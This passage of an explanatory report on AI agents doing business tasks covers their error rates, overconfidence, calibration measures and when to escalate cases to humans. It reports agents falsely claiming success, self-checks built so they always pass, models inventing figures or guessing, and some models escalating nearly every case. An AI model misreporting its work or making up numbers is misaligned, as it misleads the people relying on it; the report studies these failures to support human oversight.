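Misreading and poor judgment account for a larger share of failures among stronger agents. They caused 85% of the wrong workbooks from the 12 agents that ran on Claude and GPT models, while execution errors, made in building or delivering the workbook, caused 13%. For the eight agents on weaker models, the figures were 52% and 47%. Poeltl and colleagues report that the stronger agents made far fewer execution errors but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment, which helps explain the difference in shares.

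These remaining errors resemble people's planning mistakes. In one task, the correct answer was the amount of cash that had moved, 26.4 million, but seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million. The balance was a real figure from a complete workbook, so it showed no visible sign of error.

The agents' own checks often couldn't reveal such errors. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks, a summary cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks it summarised had broken. For instance, Grok 4.6 wrote a formula that counted cells containing "FAIL" but ignored cells containing an error code.

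A useful check would need information from outside the agent's calculation, such as a second reading of the instructions or a figure from another source. MBABench-2.0 has no human baseline, so it can't show whether experienced financial modellers would make fewer of these mistakes.

### The evidence side by side

The table compares the main studies. "Own" errors are those that people or agents made in the work that the study examined.

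| Study | Errors | Models and people tested | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez-Cruz and Shin | Own, natural | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use; no people | Games solved and false claims of victory | 17 of 63 solved; 42 false claims |
| Wang, Shao and colleagues | Own, natural | ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4; 48 freelancers | Success and time | Agents' success 32.5–49.5% lower; 88.3% less time |
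| Opsahl-Ong and colleagues | Own, natural | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro; three annotators | Correct answers and time | Agents 50.0%, people 34.6% with the whole archive |
| *AGORA* | Own, natural | Strongest model in the test; graduate researchers | Correct answers | People 82.5%, model 60.0% |
| *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* | Own, natural | Gemini 3 Pro; annotators | Correct answers and searches | Both 82.2%, often on different questions |
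| Luthra and colleagues | The team's own, natural | Agents in Claude Code; one scientist | Who erred, caught the error and fixed it | 59–68% of corrections involved several participants |
| Thorne | Someone else's, seeded | 20 models from 2025 or earlier; no people | Errors found | 2 to 12 of 12 |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Own, natural | 20 agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1; no people | Correct workbooks and causes of error | Misreading or poor judgment behind 85% of the stronger agents' wrong workbooks |

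Four of these studies gave people and agents the same task, but none counted the errors that each side noticed and fixed. The studies compared the quality of the work, which includes the effect of any corrections but doesn't isolate it. Elsewhere, agents recovered from about half of their errors in the traces that Duan and colleagues collected, and people in thinking-aloud studies caught 45% to 86% of theirs, but these figures can't be compared because the tasks and the ways of counting errors were completely different.

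### Differences that a single rate hides

Even a fair comparison of agents and workers could mislead a business if it produced only one error rate for each. An average score, for example, doesn't show how many documents need correcting. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), ChatGPT's computer-using agent earned an average of 92.84% of the available credit for audit documents, but only 50% of its documents met every requirement, so a reviewer would have to find the half that didn't.

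An agent that takes 88.3% less time than a person can complete about 8.5 tasks while the person completes one, so if both make the same number of errors per task, the agent makes about 8.5 times as many errors per hour. A reviewer who checks every task must then work about 8.5 times as fast or share the job with others. The agent could instead use the time it saves to repeat or check its work, so a test that gives both equal time might favour it more than a test that gives each one attempt.

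Many copies of one agent can repeat the same mistake. Suppose 40 clerks in different branches apply a new discount rule, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, two will get it wrong, and if they read it independently, there is almost no chance that all 40 will. If 40 copies of an agent always interpret the rule in the same way, there is a 95% chance that all are right and a 5% chance that all are wrong. The average is still two. For $n$ workers or copies with error rate $p$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance in the number who get it wrong is

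$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

The standard deviation in this example is about 1.4 if the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$) and 8.7 if they are identical ($\rho = 1$). For real agents it falls somewhere in between, because the same model can give different answers on different runs.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, two models of similar accuracy agreed with each other more than Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people. At the reported levels of agreement, two models that are each right 82% of the time would both be wrong on nearly 10% of questions, compared with about 7% for a person and Gemini. A second model is therefore a somewhat weaker check than an equally accurate person.

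Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. If two clerks treat the same discount differently, a manager may spot the inconsistency, but copies of an agent that all misread the discount rule will look consistent. But once someone finds the error, a single change to the instructions may correct every copy, whereas the manager would have to retrain each clerk who misunderstood.

Workers also remember their mistakes. A bookkeeper who once posted a payment to the wrong Northgate company will probably check the name more carefully next month. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests whether AI systems learn from experience by having them repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, and has seen little evidence that they do. A business can give an agent a written warning about the two Northgate companies, but only after a person or the agent has noticed and recorded the error. One-off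 tests leave out what an employee learns over months in the job, so they may understate how well experienced staff perform.

Finally, workers are accountable for their work. Wang, Shao and colleagues chose their freelancers partly by earlier clients' ratings, and a freelancer who invents data risks losing future work. That risk gives people a reason to check carefully, but it can also lead them to hide errors. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, and the business that delegated the work remains responsible for the result. However, an investigator can use an agent's trace to find the exact step at which the Northgate payment went to the wrong account, while a bookkeeper may no longer remember why she chose that supplier.

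## How far an agent's confidence can be trusted

A bookkeeper who isn't sure which Northgate company sent a payment can ask a colleague before she records it. An agent could do the same if it were less confident about the matches it gets wrong than about those it gets right. This ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is measured by AUROC. A business that wants to act on the agent's stated confidence, for example by checking every match below 80%, also needs the agent to be well calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated agent gives with 80% confidence are correct.

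### Ten payments

Suppose three agents match the same ten payments, and each gets six right and four wrong.

| Confidence the agent states | In the six right matches | In the four wrong matches | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 60% each | 60% each | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 99% or 90% | 99% each | 90% each | 1.00 | 0.366 | 0.324 |
| 80% or 40% | Four at 80%, two at 40% | One at 80%, three at 40% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |

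The agent that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which four matches to check. The agent that states 99% or 90% discriminates perfectly, so a person who checked its four least confident matches would find every error. But a person who took 90% at face value would not check any of the four.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the cases into $M$ groups by stated confidence. In each group, they take the gap between the share of cases that are right and the average confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

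$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

For the agent that states 99% or 90% confidence, ECE is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.366$. It would be 0.354 if both confidence levels fell into one group, so ECE depends somewhat on how researchers draw the groups.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

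$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better, and the score reflects both properties. The agent that states 80% or 40% does best because it is calibrated and gives some idea of where the errors are.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A business with enough past cases can replace each confidence figure an agent states with the agent's actual success rate at that figure. It would then read "90%" from the second agent as almost certainly wrong. This adjustment wouldn't help with the agent that always states 60%, because its figure is the same whether it is right or wrong.

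### Obtaining a confidence figure

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed 120 papers on the subject and ran their own experiments. Most of the methods they describe were designed for a model that answers a single question, and each has problems when an agent takes many steps.

| Method | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a number | Only the model's text | About one extra line per step |
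| Read the probabilities of its tokens | Access that many providers don't give | Almost nothing beyond the original run |
| Compare repeated runs | Only the model's text | Multiplies the cost by the number of repeats |
| Train a predictor on traces | Finished runs labelled as successes or failures | Cheap to run, but someone must collect and label the runs |

When asked to rate their confidence, models tend to give high, round numbers. Training on human ratings may reinforce this tendency, and the number can also shift with what the user seems to want to hear. In a long task, the model bases its estimate largely on text it wrote itself, so an error it hasn't noticed won't lower the estimate.

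Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce a given text. They can be low even when the model strongly favours one answer, because it could word that answer in several ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". They also don't account for a tool that returns wrong data. The combined probability of the tokens falls as an output gets longer, so a score based on it may mostly measure length.

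Checking whether repeated runs agree avoids the wording problem if researchers compare the meanings of answers, but actions are harder to compare. Two different database queries may return the same records, and the same query may return different records an hour later. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps also requires 500 model responses instead of 50. Some tasks can't be repeated safely. Rerunning a supplier payment, for example, would pay the supplier again. Even when repetition is safe, the runs may all agree on the same wrong match.

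A trained predictor can use patterns from the whole run. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, one of the methods in the survey, extracts features of the trace and feeds them into a simple model that estimates the chance of success. The predictor needs labelled runs from similar work, and few of these may be long enough to provide much data on late steps. Advani's detector of false success also depended on familiar work, losing much of its accuracy when it moved from airline to retail tasks.

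### From one step to the whole task

Confidence in single steps doesn't simply combine into confidence in the whole job, even if each figure is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps both succeed when a supplier's record is correct and both fail when it is wrong, and half of all records are correct. The right confidence in each step is 50%. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the job succeeds half the time. If each step instead succeeded only when the other failed, the product would still be 25%, and the job would never succeed. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

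$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, where a planning program could judge whether each step had moved the agent further from its goal. With Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' success rates predicted that 49% of runs would have no bad step in the first 20, but 62% had none. Overconfidence at each step pushes the estimate up instead. In chains of four unrelated questions, multiplying the model's stated confidences raised the calibration error from 0.16–0.20 per question to 0.36–0.53 for the chain.

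An agent can estimate at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed, rather than multiplying estimates for individual steps. Lin and colleagues asked the agent for this estimate in ALFWorld, where it had up to 50 steps, and in HotpotQA, where it had up to six steps to look up articles and answer a question. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

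| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four became much more overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. This is probably because most runs still going near the limit are likely to fail, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the HotpotQA runs that ended after three steps, but in only 13% of those that reached the sixth. For the two Qwen models, an average over all steps would hide much of the late overconfidence, because their early underconfidence partly cancels it.

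In ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the agents' own confidence estimates. The step number alone reached an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama, while the agents' estimates reached 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's estimates were worse than guessing because it tended to state higher confidence in the runs it failed. In HotpotQA, where most runs were short, the step number carried little information, and Gemini's estimates ranked its runs better than the step number did. A business would therefore have to test an agent's confidence on the business's own tasks and compare it with a simple measure such as the step number.

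The same experiment shows that labelled runs can correct calibration without making confidence useful. After Lin and colleagues adjusted Llama's estimates to match past results, the calibration error fell below 0.001, but AUROC was 0.498, about chance level. The adjustment had replaced nearly every estimate with the same average, much like the agent that always states 60%.

The agents were also highly confident when they made their first error in a run. Their average confidence in that action was 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama, but they went on to complete the task in only 10% and 8% of those runs, respectively.

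### Estimates before, during and after a task

Since an agent's own work can mislead it, an estimate made before the work starts might be more reliable. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made at different stages of 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, so the test measures how well a model judges the work of another agent like itself, without any memory of doing that work.

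Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. In another version of this final review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Each cell below gives the average estimate, followed by AUROC.

| Model | Tasks that succeeded | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
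|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%; 0.62 | 73%; 0.58 | 61%; 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%; 0.64 | 61%; 0.55 | 47%; 0.64 |

Every average confidence estimate is far too high. In ordinary reviews, the models reported at least 70% confidence in 72% of the changes that had failed, so a rule that sent only cases below 70% to a person would have missed most of the failures. Barkan and colleagues had found that earlier models were similarly overconfident before programming tasks.

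For all three models, estimates made before attempting a task separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. One explanation is that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. In a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy piece of code, it gave 82%, but the code failed. The advantage of early estimates is only a tentative finding, because none of the differences in AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.50–0.75 before the attempt and 0.46–0.70 after it.

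Of the methods tested, looking for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus. In one task, a change added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetched. An ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that the code building the response still left out the identifier. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

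Part of the improvement may come from lower numbers rather than better judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, and Kaddour and colleagues got an ECE of 0.01 by mathematically adjusting the estimates from its ordinary reviews. Stating 35% every time would do about as well. Gemini and Opus lowered their estimates more for failures than for successes, which suggests they found real problems, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

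Estimates made during a run were hard to interpret because confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the task succeeded. It fell in 97% of Opus's tasks and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. Three-quarters of the way through, Opus's average estimate of success was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. Lin and colleagues found overconfidence late in runs, but the two results may not conflict, because the studies measured lateness differently. Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates at the same fraction of every run, while Lin and colleagues compared them by step number, so their late estimates came only from runs that had not yet ended. Kaddour and colleagues also asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

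Consulting several models before the work wouldn't have solved the problem. The three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Bias towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's changes more highly than Gemini's, and all the average ratings were too high.

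### Predicting whether an analysis would hold up

Unlike programming tasks, many business questions, such as whether a price change reduced sales, have no tests that show whether the answer is right. One substitute is to check whether the agent would reach the same conclusion again. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

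They ran the analysis 100 times per dataset, with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as adding irrelevant columns or hiding the column names. They then ran it another 100 times after shuffling the values in each column, which destroyed any real relationship. In some of these runs the agent still found a strong relationship, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable result.

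A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues compared these estimates with the share of runs that actually did. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, so the supervisor rarely identified an answer as unusually high or low.

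Repeating the analysis was more informative. All 11 datasets produced a "yes" in at least one run, but for six of them, the full set of runs didn't support that conclusion. Five runs were enough to classify most datasets correctly, but the three most ambiguous needed far more.

Some of the variation comes from the questions themselves. Twenty-nine teams of human researchers had already analysed one of the datasets to determine whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. About 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's supported a "yes", and the human conclusions were more evenly spread across the scale. The study did not test whether the human analysts could predict how well their conclusions would hold up.

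### Guessing when the answer is missing

An agent that lacks a piece of information can say so or guess, and models differ enormously in which they do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall in fields such as business, law and health, without search tools or documents. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company, which tests AI models independently, reports how often a model answers correctly and, separately, what it calls the hallucination rate:

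$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{unanswered}}.$$

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 25%, which is the 10 wrong answers divided by the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. The share of its answers that are wrong is lower, at 10 of 70, or about 14%.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis also reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), both at maximum effort.

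A model can know more than others and still guess more often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the list, at 68%, but its overall score was 46. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is more than two thirds of those it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was 11% and the overall score was 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

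A developer can also reduce guessing quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse again.

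These rates come from tests of single factual questions and can't predict how often an agent will make or miss an error in multi-step work. The agent in the Northgate example could have checked the sender's name on the payment, whereas the test deliberately prevents lookups. The agent had also found an open invoice for the right amount, so no gap in its knowledge would have prompted it to decline. A low hallucination rate is more relevant when an agent can't read a bill and must either leave a cell empty or invent a number, but a business would still need to test that choice in the task itself.

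## When an agent should send a case to a human

Even with a good estimate of how likely an agent is to be right, a business still has to decide how high that likelihood must be for the agent to act without human review. The threshold depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of having a person check the case. A 90% chance of being right is ample for categorising a €5 expense, but probably too low for a payment that can't be reversed.

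### The basic threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's action is right, $W$ the cost of a wrong action and $L$ the cost of a human review. Assume for now that the reviewer always gets the case right. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$, while escalating costs $L$. Escalation is cheaper when

$$(1-p)W > L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < 1 - \frac{L}{W}.$$

The escalation threshold is $1 - L/W$, where $L$ is the cost of a human review and $W$ is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a bookkeeper's review costs €10 and a wrong posting costs €200 to sort out. The threshold is then $1 - 10/200 = 0.95$. If a match has a 97% chance of being right, posting it has an expected cost of €6, so the agent should post it. At 88%, the expected cost is €24, so the agent should send the match for the €10 review.

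If the agent is overconfident by 0.10, it puts the 88% match at 98% and posts it, which costs an expected €14 more than a review. Because it still compares its estimate with 0.95, it acts whenever the true probability is at least 0.85. The expected extra cost falls from €20 for a case at 0.85 to zero at 0.95. Outside that range, the agent makes the same decision as it would with a correct estimate.

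An agent that is underconfident by 0.10 escalates every case, including those it would certainly get right, because a case would need a true probability of success of 1.05 to pass. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If the human errs at rate $h$ and a human error also costs $W$, escalating costs $L + hW$, and the threshold becomes

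$$1 - h - \frac{L}{W}.$$

With $h = 0.03$, the confidence threshold for posting without review drops from 0.95 to 0.92. The 88% match should still go to the bookkeeper, because the expected cost is €16 with her review and €24 if the agent posts it itself. If she got 8% of such matches wrong, the expected cost with review would rise to €26, and the agent would do better to post the match itself. $h$ should be her error rate on the cases that reach her, which will probably be harder than average.

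### From rejecting a case to choosing who handles it

The threshold comes from research on pattern recognition, in which a program sorts inputs into classes. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting an input instead of classifying it, and how errors fall as rejections rise. For a yes-or-no question where a rejection is a fraction $c$ as bad as an error, the program should answer yes if the probability of yes is above $1 - c$, answer no if it is below $c$, and reject everything in between. In the bookkeeping example, $c$ is $L/W$, or 0.05.

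To apply Chow's rule, an agent needs to know only which side of the threshold a case is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. If most of the agent's work is fairly reliable, this is easier at a threshold of 0.8 than at 0.95, because an error of a few points can change the decision in many more cases at 0.95.

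*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule stops being optimal if the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of this research, using a single threshold means assuming that confidence is equally reliable across all cases. Separate thresholds, though they take more data to set, avoid this assumption. For example, an agent that is overconfident only about foreign suppliers could have a higher threshold for their invoices. Alternatively, the business could correct the agent's confidence figures for those suppliers and keep one threshold.

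Chow's rule treats rejection as having a fixed cost, whoever receives the case. Research on "learning to defer" also takes into account how well the human would do. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if only errors matter, a system makes the fewest by deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. Once a review has a cost, the expected saving from deferring is

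$$W(a - p) - L,$$

where $a$ is the human's chance of being right on this particular case. With $W = 200$ and $L = 10$, two invented cases show why the most uncertain case isn't always the best one to hand over.

| Case | Agent's chance of being right | Human's chance of being right | Expected saving from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred receipt that nobody can read | 60% | 62% | −€6 |
| Two suppliers with similar names | 85% | 99% | €18 |

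A rule based only on the agent's uncertainty would send the receipt first, but the bookkeeper could do little more than guess about it, whereas she can settle the question of the suppliers with a phone call. Mozannar and Sontag call this kind of advantage side information, which the expert has and the model lacks. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that what matters for an agent in the middle of a task is whether intervening now would change the outcome, which is different from how likely the run is to fail.

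How work is divided between a model and a human expert can also affect how the model should be trained. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a simple model that can learn only one of them well. A model trained on all the cases does poorly on both groups. If the expert is excellent on the larger group, training the model on the smaller group and sending the expert the rest works better. A business that buys a finished model can't retrain it like this, but it can choose which kinds of case to give the model. To choose well, the business needs records of how its staff perform on each kind, and many businesses have such records only for the agent.

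### Where models set the threshold

An agent that acts without asking has in effect placed the case above some threshold, even if nobody specified one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in eight models. They used records of real human decisions: whether guests kept hotel bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether people judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

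The model first predicted the human decision. Each case came with a statistic on how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then received its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted each model's escalation rate against its accuracy on each kind of case and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate as the model's threshold.

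The last column below, calculated from $1 - L/W$, gives the ratio of error cost to review cost at which each threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Ratio of error cost to review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

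A threshold above 100% means the line never fell to 50%, so the model would escalate most cases even if it were always right. None of the thresholds is wrong in itself, because at this stage the models had no information about costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts far more readily, even with the same instructions. Neither the size of a model nor its maker predicted its threshold.

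DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. They measured its escalation rate without the accuracy statistic, then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). If removing the statistic changes how often a model escalates for some other reason, the method wrongly attributes that change to the model's estimate of its accuracy.

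An average can hide large errors in an agent's estimate of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by up to 27 on one type of Wikipedia comment. Raising or lowering its confidence by a fixed amount would not correct both errors.

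### Teaching the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold for acting at 75% accuracy. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated the kinds of case on which its accuracy was below that threshold and acted on the others.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cost information nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
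| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither reasoning nor cost information helped much alone. Reasoning without cost information made its predictions more accurate, but it escalated less and so acted on too many cases. GPT-5-mini improved with just the cost information, perhaps because it always does a little reasoning. Both models are smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, which reason by default and may need only the cost information.

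Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the statistic, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result exceeded the cost of a review. The examples covered three of the four kinds of decision, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as a review. The model then made the right choice in 100% of cases in nearly every test, including those on films, the kind of decision left out of training.

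Without the statistic, accuracy fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even these results overstate how well it did, because at an extreme cost ratio almost any figure leads to the right decision. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, so the model will escalate whether it invents 75% or 85%. At a ratio of four, where the invented figure matters, it was right in only 48% to 68% of cases.

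The training therefore taught the model how to use a probability but not how to estimate one. This is still useful because a business can supply the probability from its own records. If people have checked several hundred of the agent's matches for a certain type of payment, the share that were right is a better input than the agent's own estimate. The experiment also assumed fixed, known costs, which few businesses have.

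### Escalating during a long task

In a long task, the cost of a wrong action depends on whether anyone can still undo it. Let $r$ be the chance that someone finds and repairs an error before it does harm, and $C$ the cost of that repair. The expected cost of an error is then

$$(1 - r)W + rC.$$

Suppose that while the Northgate match is still in a draft, the chance $r$ of a later repair is 60% and the repair costs €5. The expected cost of an error is $0.4 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 5 = 83$ euros, and the threshold is $1 - 10/83$, or about 0.88. Just before the money leaves the bank, $r$ drops to zero and the threshold rises to 0.95. A match with a 90% chance of being right can therefore go into the draft without review, but a person should check it before payment.

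A check at that point can also be worthwhile when no single match needs one. If each of 40 matches has a 98% chance of being right, all are above the threshold, but their combined expected error cost is $40 \times 0.02 \times 200 = 160$ euros. Reviewing them one by one would cost €400, but a quick comparison of all 40 supplier names would be worth up to €160 if it caught every error.

Evidence about the agent's work accumulates as the task proceeds, so the agent must also decide how long to wait before escalating. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem. Its system hands over to a stronger model instead of a person, but the same mathematics applies if $L$ is the cost of the handover and $h$ is the error rate of whoever takes over.

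The agent starts with its usual success rate as its estimated chance of success, then updates the estimate after each step. Suppose it succeeds in 60% of tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A step then shows a warning sign, such as low probabilities for the agent's own words, that is twice as common in runs that fail as in runs that succeed. The odds halve to 0.75 to 1, so the estimated chance of success falls to about 43%. Shaikh estimates each sign's weight from past runs with known results, because a model can be wrong even when its words have high probabilities.

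One simple rule compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. If each step costs $k$ and the task has $T$ steps, the threshold at step $t$ is

$$1 - h - \frac{L}{W} + \frac{(T - t)k}{W}.$$

At the last step, this threshold is the same as before. At earlier steps it is higher, because escalating also saves the cost of the remaining steps. But the rule leaves out a third option, taking one more step before deciding. When steps cost little, waiting is often best, since the next step may show that the agent is on the right track.

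In Shaikh's simulation of 40-step tasks, the simple rule escalated 62% of the tasks almost immediately because its first-step threshold of 0.83 was above the agent's usual success rate of 60%. It ended with 93.4% of the answers right. The optimal rule kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the run, then raised it to 0.75 at the very end. It escalated only 40% of the tasks, got 96.0% right and cost less.

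Waiting did so little harm because nothing in the simulation could go permanently wrong before the last step. For an agent that posts entries and sends money, the nearest equivalent of that step is the next action that nobody can undo. The agent should usually gather evidence until just before that action and then apply the full threshold.

All of this depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimates are. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the extra cost from wrong estimates is at most $W$ times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the correct one. With $W = 200$ and an average gap of 0.10, that is up to €20 per case. He also tested the worst kind of error by making some failing runs look exactly like successful ones. When 30% of failing runs looked successful, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases the agent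 escalated fell from 47% to 37%. A better threshold can't catch these failures, because the agent has no evidence that distinguishes them from successes.

In a small test with real models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked on 257 programming tasks and could hand over to the 7-billion-parameter version. Using a constant threshold, it escalated 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7% of all the tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% with about the same amount of computation. The average error rate of whoever takes over can mislead. In this test, the larger model failed 19% of all the tasks but 44% of those the smaller model had failed.

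Some reasons to escalate become apparent only after an agent starts work. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. The agent could fill a gap only by asking a simulated colleague the right question. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps. When it could also explore the database, it asked about 61%.

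The table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
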